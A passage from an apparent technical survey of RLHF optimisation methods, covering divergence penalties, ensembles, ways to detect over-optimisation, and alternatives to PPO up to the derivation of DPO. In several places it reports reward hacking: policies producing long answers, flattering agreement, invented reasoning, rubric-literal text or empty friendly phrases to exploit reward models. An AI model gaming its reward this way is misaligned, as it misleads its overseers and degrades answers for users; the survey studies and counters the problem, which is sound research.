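χ² = average, over responses drawn from π, of [ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1 ]

Suppose a policy gives 1% probability to a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference model. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

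Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this penalty. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting model's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

The guarantee is cautious. With ρ = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, it promises an improvement from best-of-4 but none from best-of-64.

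In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. This difference is smaller than the spread between random seeds with the KL penalty, which was 0.27. With the chi-squared penalty, the spread was 0.07. Both rewards also depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty coefficient.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested Rényi divergences as penalties. The order-2 divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalise large probability ratios more. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and made the reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of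 orders 2 to 10, they rose and usually levelled off.

These runs all used the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues also note that scores from common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The case for replacing the KL penalty is therefore good if extreme scores appear, but weak for a typical reward model.

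Their analysis also shows why best-of-n avoids the catastrophic case under the tails they study. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the starting model, so it cannot concentrate on one that the starting model almost never writes.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble scores each response with several separately trained reward models and uses the average or lowest score. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose quality and error have equal variances, so that half of a gain in one model's score reflects better quality. Averaging four models raises that share to 80% if their errors are independent, but only to 62% if half of the error variance is common to all four. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, conclude in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

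Newer rewards based on written rubrics have similar problems. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), policies learn to satisfy the rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their responses falls, and they exploit the biases of the language model that grades them. One countermeasure drops a random part of the rubric at every training step. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

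Fresh labels address the problem more directly, because they cover the text that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and start with a new reward model, the total is

k · (d/k) [ α − β ln(d/k) ] = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The score at the original peak is βd, so two rounds would raise it by 69% and four would more than double it. This assumes that distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the first. The second assumption becomes harder to meet as responses improve and the differences between them shrink. In a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, labels from better models improved the policy without increasing the amount of data. This supports the estimate that more rounds would raise the score, but not the estimated size of the gain.

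### How to find the turning point in a run

The reward and KL curves cannot show when quality begins to fall, because the reward can keep rising and the divergence can stay within its limit while the policy gets worse (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026). A KL threshold from another project is also unreliable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at divergences that models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediately collapsing.

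Best-of-n sampling can reveal problems with a reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Developers can sample many responses to each of a few hundred prompts, use the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and so on, and ask labellers to compare the winners. If quality stops improving at a small n, the reward model needs more work. Gao and colleagues found similar relations between proxy and gold scores for best-of-n and PPO, so it is also sensible to start checking a PPO run closely when it reaches the proxy score at which best-of-n stopped improving. This is only a rough guide. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which true reward fell from the start, and others in which it fell or stalled and then recovered at larger n.

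Scoring regular snapshots of the policy with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, can help reveal over-optimisation during a run. A widening gap between the two models' scores is a reason to collect human judgements. Comparing the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data also helps. When Bai and colleagues' policies became too cautious, their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range for that data, but their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples.

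Human comparisons between snapshots are the most direct evidence, but small samples can mislead. A fall in win rate from 65% to 60% is about 1.6 standard errors with 500 comparisons per snapshot, and about 3.3 with 2,000. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists behaviours that labellers should also look for, including increasingly long answers, flattering agreement and invented reasoning.

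Some recent methods automate the decision to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an outlier-based detector to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4 preferred the results to those of a run with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when its score on a separate evaluation declines. In tests on simulated training curves, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. The over-optimised curves were modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, and the error rate on real runs could be quite different. Both methods require earlier snapshots of the policy, because a decline shows up only after training has passed the best one.

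## Methods that kept the reward model but replaced PPO

PPO needs four networks in memory, samples responses throughout training and is sensitive to its hyperparameters. Several groups therefore looked for simpler ways to reach the same target distribution or a similar one. Most of their methods still scored responses with a reward model or a classifier, but the losses resemble supervised fine-tuning more than reinforcement learning.

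### Choosing the target first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, begin by writing down the distribution they want. Their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), starts from features φ that a program can compute for any text, such as whether a biography is about a woman, and from the average value each feature should have. Many distributions have those averages. The target p is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model:

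p(x) = π_ref(x) exp( Σ λ_i φ_i(x) ) / Z

GDC's target is the KL-regularised target with Σ λ_i φ_i in place of r/β. In RLHF, someone chooses β, and the mix of outputs follows from that choice. In GDC, they choose the desired average of each feature φ_i, then use samples from the original model to search for the λ_i that produce those averages. In one experiment, 7.4% of the original model's biographies were about women, and the goal was 50%. Reaching it requires multiplying the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or 2.53. The resulting target has a KL divergence of only 0.65 nats from the original model.

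To train the policy, GDC minimises KL(p ‖ π), the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the program draws texts from a proposal distribution q and weights them:

∇KL(p ‖ π) = − average, over texts x drawn from q, of [ p(x)/q(x) ] ∇ ln π(x)

The proposal starts as the original model, and GDC replaces it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target. If every text must contain a certain word, then in the first round all texts with the word have the same weight and the rest have none, so the update is ordinary fine-tuning on filtered samples. Once the proposal generates a text five times as often as the original model did, that text's weight falls to a fifth. This correction preserves the original proportions among acceptable texts. GDC needs no value function, but it needs fresh samples and the original model's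 probability for each.

Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with KL-penalised PPO on 17 tasks, using GPT-2. PPO satisfied the constraints slightly more often, but its outputs varied much less. When the task was to write very positive text, two sentences made up 7,978 of PPO's 10,000 samples. GDC fell short of its targets. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, and the share about science rose from 1.5% to 20%, against a target of 40%.

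### What each direction of KL covers

PPO with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π\*), which averages over replies sampled from the policy π. Minimising the forward divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π), gives a different policy when the network cannot represent the target π\*, for example when the target has two peaks, the replies "yes please" and "no thanks", but the policy must choose each word independently.

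| Reply | Target | Best policy under forward KL | Best policy under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes please | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| no thanks | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| yes thanks | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| no please | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Forward KL from the target (nats) | | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| Reverse KL from the target (nats) | | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a policy that misses replies the target often produces, so the best policy covers both peaks, even though half of its replies are muddled. Under reverse KL, the heavy penalty is for giving replies that the target rarely produces, so the best policy settles on one peak and almost never gives the other reply. An equally good policy settles on "no thanks" instead. A real language model can condition on its first word and could match this target under either direction, which was GX-Chen and colleagues' point about flexible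 policies.

### Baselines and other divergences

GDC's update looks like a policy gradient in which the reward is P(x)/π(x), where P is the target before division by Z. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this "reward" averages Σ P(x) = Z over samples from any policy, so there is nothing to maximise. They also show that the gradient estimate is noisy for the same reason as in reinforcement learning, and that a baseline reduces the noise in the same way.

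The natural baseline is Z, which makes the weight proportional to p(x)/π(x) − 1. When the policy matches the target, every weight is zero and training stops changing the policy. Without the baseline, every sample would still have a positive weight, and sampling noise would keep changing the policy. In a test with a batch size of 256 that required the word "amazing", GDC with the baseline needed 1 million samples before half of its texts contained the word. GDC without the baseline never reached half.

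Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extend the method to a whole family of divergences. Each member has a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and

D_f(π ‖ p) = average, over x drawn from p, of f( π(x)/p(x) )

∇D_f = average, over x drawn from π, of f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇ ln π(x)

The quantity −f′ therefore acts as the reward for each sample. The table gives its value for a text that the policy writes too rarely, about as often as it should, or too often. The reverse KL column omits a constant, since adding a constant to the reward does not change the average gradient.

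| p(x)/π(x) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

When a model is trained with forward KL, a single text can dominate a batch if the model gives it much less probability than the target distribution does. With reverse KL, the strongest updates often lower a text's probability, which can lead to collapse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the model and target distributions from an equal mixture of the two, avoids both extremes.

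Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on GPT-2 and other small models. With a sentiment reward and β = 0.1, reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores and the least variety. Forward KL did worst of the four at including a given word, even as measured by forward KL, probably because its gradients were so noisy. Jensen–Shannon gave one of the best trade-offs in every experiment that compared reward with variety. Reverse KL cannot be used with a strict filter, because it is infinite if the target gives zero probability to texts that the policy can write.

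### Weighting samples by reward

Reward-weighted regression, described earlier, weights each sample only by its total reward, R, and so avoids importance weights. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) developed the method for robots, which cannot safely try out random policies.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract a value function V from the reward:

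loss = − average, over stored samples, of exp( (R − V(s))/β ) ln π(a | s)

Minimising this loss trains the policy to match the usual target distribution under forward KL, with the policy that generated the samples as the reference. The reference changes as new samples replace old ones, so nothing keeps the trained policy close to the initial model.

For a language model, the value function would matter mainly for comparisons between prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 5 and 6 and those to another score 0 and 1. At β = 1, plain reward weighting gives the first prompt e⁵, or about 148, times as much influence, although the responses differ by one point in both cases. Subtracting each prompt's average score, which the value function estimates, removes the imbalance. Very large weights can still occur, so Peng and colleagues cap them. Their experiments used simulated bodies, such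 as a humanoid and a dog, so they don't show whether the method works for text.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replace the weights with labels. Their program sorts all samples by reward into five equal groups and puts a special token for the group in front of each prompt. The model trains on every group, good and bad, and then writes new samples with the token for the best group. Only the order of the rewards matters, so their scale has no effect. The loss for a sample in group k is

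loss = −ln π(y | x, k) + β Σ_t KL( π_ref ‖ π ) at token t

Quark's KL term covers the full vocabulary at each position and takes the divergence in the opposite direction from PPO's penalty. Quark needs a reward function, the reference policy and new samples in every round, but no value function.

Lu and colleagues used a commercial toxicity score as the reward for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the worst toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. These worst scores averaged 0.527 for GPT-2, 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark, whose text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's by an automatic measure. Human judges picked Quark's text and PPO's as less toxic equally often on prompts like those in training (12% each), but picked Quark's more often on writing prompts from another dataset (15% against 8%).

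### Fine-tuning on the best samples

The simplest filter keeps one response per prompt. RAFT, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, repeats three steps:

1. Sample K responses to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on those responses, then return to step 1.

These steps can run separately, so only one network has to be in memory at a time. A KL penalty is optional. To apply it, the program subtracts β times the log ratio from each score before it picks the best.

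Without that penalty, RAFT has no fixed target. If each round matched its filtered samples perfectly, one round at K = 32 would give the best-of-32 distribution, 2.5 nats from the starting model. A second round would give best-of-1,024, because each of its 32 samples would already be the best of 32. After ten rounds, the policy would be about 34 nats from the starting model. Real fine-tuning matches the samples less exactly, but repeated rounds still move the policy towards the top-scoring response, and the number of rounds partly controls how far it moves, as β does in the KL-regularised objective.

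Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Average reward rose from 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.29 with RAFT (K = 32) and 2.08 with their main PPO run. RAFT took about 7 hours, while the fastest PPO setting took 8.7. In 100 comparisons, people preferred RAFT's response 66 times and PPO's 14 times.

The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage. To fit PPO into memory, the researchers trained only small added matrices, whereas RAFT updated the whole network. A PPO run with a weaker KL penalty reached a reward of 2.16 and lost to RAFT by only 44 to 32, although its text was less fluent by the automatic measure. RAFT's responses were also about a fifth longer than those of the main PPO run. The results support RAFT more as an option for groups with limited memory than as a better optimiser.

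### Ranking responses

Filtering discards the information in the rejected responses. RRHF, from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, uses it by making the policy's own probabilities follow the reward model's ranking. Each response i gets a score p_i, its average log probability per token, and the loss is

loss = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), over pairs where r_i < r_j, − ln π(best response)

The first part of the loss is zero once every pair of responses is in the right order. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the response with the highest reward. Training uses responses collected beforehand, which can come from any model or person, so it needs neither a reference policy nor a value function.

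Yuan and colleagues started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. When human judges compared RRHF with PPO, RRHF had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses. The PPO settings came from a run with a different model, so better tuning might have changed the result. The trained policies' rewards were usually close to the average reward of the best responses in their training data. Removing the ranking term lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14, so the rejected responses helped somewhat.

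The researchers also tried sampling from the latest policy during training. The reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to reply with friendly, empty phrases such as thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 restored sensible text but lowered the reward to −0.86. The fixed set of responses had limited over-optimisation, and without that limit RRHF needed the reference policy.

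SLiC-HF, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, ranks one pair at a time and asks for a margin δ:

loss = max( 0, δ − ln π(y_w | x) + ln π(y_l | x) ) − λ ln π(y_ref | x)

The last term is a supervised fine-tuning loss on a reference summary or a high-ranked sample. It keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring a second copy of the model. In the main version, the supervised model writes eight summaries per post, and a ranking model reads them two at a time to pick the winners of a knockout tournament. The ranking model agreed with human choices 73.2% of the time, against 71.3% for a model that scored each summary alone.

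Human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from the 6-billion-parameter PPO policy of Stiennon and colleagues by 66% to 34%. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, averaging 37 words to PPO's 33, and at equal length the two models' summaries were similar in quality. When SLiC-HF used the ordinary reward model instead of the ranking model, its lead of 56% to 44% was not statistically significant.

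Zhao and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning on the responses that labellers preferred, which the main studies from 2019 to 2022 had not done. They used the ranking model to judge each method's summaries against human-written ones.

| Training | Wins against human-written summaries | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.7% | 31.2 |
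| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF on human comparisons, no reward model | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The ranking model also chose the training data for two of these methods, so its scores favour them. But human raters agreed about the largest gap. Choosing among four summaries, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the one from the model fine-tuned on the best of eight samples 5% of the time. At least on this task, learning from rejected responses therefore added far more than imitating good ones.

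### Costs and later use

| Method | Networks needed during policy updates | Sampling | Use of the reference policy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Four | Before every set of updates | KL penalty | Sensitive to settings |
| GDC | Policy, proposal and original model | Throughout | Defines the target | Noisy weights; a baseline helps |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Policy and value function | New and stored samples | None beyond the sampling policy | Large weights need a cap |
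| Quark | Policy and reference policy | Every round, keeping old samples | Exact KL penalty, opposite direction | Good in its authors' tests |
| RAFT | Policy | Every round | Optional | Fluency stayed steady |
| RRHF | Policy | Once, before training | None | Good on fixed samples; exploited the reward model on fresh ones |
| SLiC-HF | Policy | Once, or never | None, apart from the fine-tuning term | Good on its own samples; length kept growing on human comparisons |

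Most of the savings come from doing the sampling and scoring separately from the updates. SLiC-HF sampled roughly as many summaries as Stiennon and colleagues' PPO run, but it sampled them all from one fixed model, so many machines could generate them at once.

Filtered imitation is still in use. When DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model in 2025, it sampled answers from a partly trained version, discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of the rest. Researchers also continue to study distribution matching. *f-PO* (2024) applies f-divergences to preference optimisation, and Dymetman's 2026 analysis of right-or-wrong rewards concerns the same filtered target that GDC uses for strict constraints.

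### What the ranking losses lacked

The version of SLiC-HF that trains directly on human comparisons is very similar to direct preference optimisation. It uses no reward model or sampling, and it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Unlike direct preference optimisation, its loss sets a fixed target margin between the two log probabilities. Under the KL-regularised objective, the log odds between the responses should instead shift by (r_w − r_l)/β from their value under the reference policy.

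Suppose the preferred response is longer, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the rejected one 10⁻¹⁰. The log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one start at −23. If 73% of labellers prefer the longer response, the reward gap is 1, so at β = 0.1 the target's log odds are −13, and the preferred response should remain less likely than the rejected one. With a margin of 1, SLiC-HF raises the log odds to +1, a shift of 24 nats, and it would do the same if 55% or 99% of labellers had preferred the longer response.

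This may also explain why the summaries kept getting longer. A shorter response usually has a higher log probability, so pairs in which labellers preferred the shorter one often satisfy the margin from the start and add nothing to the ranking loss. The pairs that do contribute are mostly those in which labellers preferred the longer response. Zhao and colleagues instead suspect that the cause was training on text written by other models. RRHF reduces the length problem by averaging over tokens, but it too compares only the policy's probabilities for different responses and ignores the reference policy's.

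## How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model

In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is about as simple as SLiC-HF's but has the KL-regularised target as its optimum. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have already compared. It needs no separate reward model, no value function and no sampling during training.

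### What was wrong with PPO training

Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF complex and often unstable. They objected to training several networks and to sampling from the policy inside the training loop. Good evidence supports these complaints, though some of it appeared after their paper.

PPO took a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning.

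The four networks also took a lot of memory. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) put PPO's memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. The earlier estimates for 6.9-billion-parameter networks gave a smaller ratio, but they left out the intermediate results of each calculation.

Sampling took most of the training time. When Santacroce and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by updating only small added matrices, each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which 17.23 went to running the networks and the rest to updating them. Part of the delay arose because memory had room for only one sample at a time. The researchers then made all four networks share one set of base weights, switching the added matrices on for the policy and value function and off for the other two. This let them fit four samples in memory at once and cut the time per sample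 to 6.47 seconds.

PPO was also sensitive to its settings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated failed runs and hyperparameter searches. With a basic version of PPO, the losses converged and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had learned to give long, predictable answers that the reward model scored too highly. Of the many fixes they tried, only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for randomness kept training stable for long.

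Rafailov and colleagues trace some of PPO's instability to β ln Z, the offset that a good baseline would subtract from the reward. PPO has to learn this baseline with a value function, which can itself be hard to train.

The extra networks, the sampling and the noisy updates come from PPO itself, but the long, predictable answers came at least partly from errors in the reward model, which a better optimiser might have exploited sooner. The over-optimised summaries of 2020 are another example. Labelling is a separate expense, and Stiennon and colleagues paid for thousands of hours of it. DPO addresses the problems of PPO, but it still learns from human comparisons, so if labellers favour long answers, the policy can learn to write them.

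### Solving the target distribution for the reward

For a given reward, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective is the target distribution derived earlier:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Earlier methods started with a reward and looked for this policy. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln[ π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

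The last term is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

= σ( β ln[ π\*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) ] + β ln Z(x) − β ln[ π\*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ] − β ln Z(x) )

= σ( β ln[ π\*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β ln[ π\*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

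The two copies of β ln Z(x) cancel, which leaves only probabilities that a language model can supply.

The earlier example with three responses shows that this works. At β = 1, Z was 2.154, so ln Z is 0.77.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio | Log ratio plus ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 2 |

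The last column contains the original rewards. Even without ln Z, the log ratios of C and A differ by 1.23 + 0.77 = 2, which is the reward gap between them. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers C to A is therefore σ(2), or 88%.

Nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and maximises the probability of the labellers' choices:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

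This is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Computing the loss requires running both responses through the policy and the reference policy and summing each response's token log probabilities. The reference policy and the responses stay fixed during training, so the reference log probabilities can be computed once beforehand. If the reference policy is kept in memory instead, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes by the accounting in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), half the 280 that PPO needs.

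The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses, because Z cancels there too.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward has an equivalent version that can be written as a log ratio, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Among equivalent rewards, exactly one equals β ln(π/π_ref) for some policy π. This is the version for which Z is 1, shown in the log ratio column of the table.

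### What each update does

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇loss = −β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) [ ∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x) ]

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) gives a pair more weight the more its implicit rewards favour the rejected response. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2.

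The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer C to A, and let g be the gap between the implicit rewards of C and A. The average push towards a wider gap is proportional to 0.88 σ(−g) − 0.12 σ(g). This is 0.38 at the start of training, when g is 0, falls to zero when g reaches about 2, and is negative beyond that. Without the weight, the push would be 0.76 at every gap, so training would keep widening it.

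Rafailov and colleagues tried one such method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. A summariser they trained with it repeated the word "when" over and over.

DPO also avoids SLiC-HF's problem with length. In the earlier example, where 73% of labellers preferred a long response, DPO's loss is lowest at log odds of −13, as the KL-regularised objective requires, rather than at SLiC-HF's +1.

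The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, the preferred response can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the best policy, and the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

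If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits their choices. DPO then learns a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data, as would a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

A problem more specific to DPO arises when every label for a pair favours the same response. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap is best. Unanimous labels are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. The ideal solution gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so β no longer limits how far the policy moves. A reward model has no finite best gap for such a pair either, but in practice its scores are finite when reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty is then weighed against those finite scores. DPO relies instead on short training and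 the network's limited ability to fit each pair separately. Lambert describes a variant, identity preference optimisation, whose loss has a finite target for the difference between the log ratios.

The three-response example also shows what happens when the network cannot represent the best policy. Suppose the network must keep A twice as likely as B and can change only the probability of C. Maximising the KL-regularised objective at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.37. Even when the preference rates are exactly right, DPO gives C a probability of 0.45 if all the comparisons are between C and A, and 0.23 if they are all between C and B. The choice of pairs affects the result when the network is restricted in this way. Large language models are flexible enough that this may matter less than the other two assumptions, but nobody can check it directly because the best policy is unknown.

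When the preference data leave out some responses, the DPO loss does not determine the policy. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and 73% of labellers prefer B. The loss is lowest when B is 1.36 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C. The target policy gives C a probability of 0.34, but a policy that gives it 0.90 can have the same loss. The data would not determine a reward model's score for C either. But PPO would sample C often under the second policy, and each time it would subtract β times ln 9 (2.2 nats) from the reward, because C is nine times as likely as under the reference model. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so its loss does not penalise this drift.

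Coverage is best when the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. People who reuse public comparisons often don't have the model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference policy.

### Sentiment with a known reward

The original paper tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening.

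"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on a learned reward, PPO on the true reward, unlikelihood training and fine-tuning on the preferred continuations. It measured the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps over 22 runs with different settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence, even above PPO on the true reward.

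No policy can beat the exact optimum for the true reward, so PPO's shortfall in that comparison came from imperfect optimisation, not from a bad reward model. The researchers had tuned this PPO baseline, normalising the rewards and using batches of 1,024 samples. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar shortfall in 2019, and longer training removed most of it. The comparison is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective efficiently, but it does not show the best PPO can do.

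The classifier always chose the more positive text, so the labels lacked the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. DPO still performed well, which suggests that it can work despite modest violations of that assumption.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For summaries, Rafailov and colleagues used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At a sampling temperature of 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries were no better than those of the original GPT-J, while the quality of DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries gave no significant improvement over the supervised model.

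People also compared three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts, a simple one about which summary was better and another that included concision as a criterion.

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Wins, human judges | Wins, GPT-4 with concise prompt | Wins, GPT-4 with simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
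| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated PPO above DPO. The paper's main results use the concise prompt because its win rates were closer to people's. On the DPO comparison, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. The human result favours DPO by about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent, but some pairs had more than one judge, so the margin is less certain.

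The PPO baseline looks weak. The supervised model, from which PPO started, won 43% of its comparisons with PPO, only about 1.5 standard errors below an even split. PPO also won just 57% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, while the 6.7-billion-parameter policy of 2020 won roughly 70% and Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO policy won 67.6%. The best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy of Huang and colleagues won nearly 80%, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a prompt adapted from the DPO paper. The judges and base models differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but all three are well above 57%.

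Rafailov and colleagues then gave both policies news articles to summarise, though neither had trained on news. At a temperature of 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. This is encouraging for DPO because PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have helped it to generalise. But the result comes from the same PPO run, so it has the same weakness.

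### Dialogue without a working PPO baseline

For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons and Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters. No supervised fine-tuned version was available, so they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

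The researchers tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but it did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B model with any prompt or temperature they tried. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset.

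Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, and the result against it shows that DPO learned at least as much from the preference comparisons as a reward model with heavy sampling did. But best-of-128 is not a full substitute for PPO as a baseline, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could reach a higher peak than best-of-n.

The three tasks give strong evidence that DPO works and needs far less compute than PPO, but only weak evidence that it beats well-tuned PPO, because only the sentiment task had a carefully tuned PPO baseline.

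### What DPO keeps

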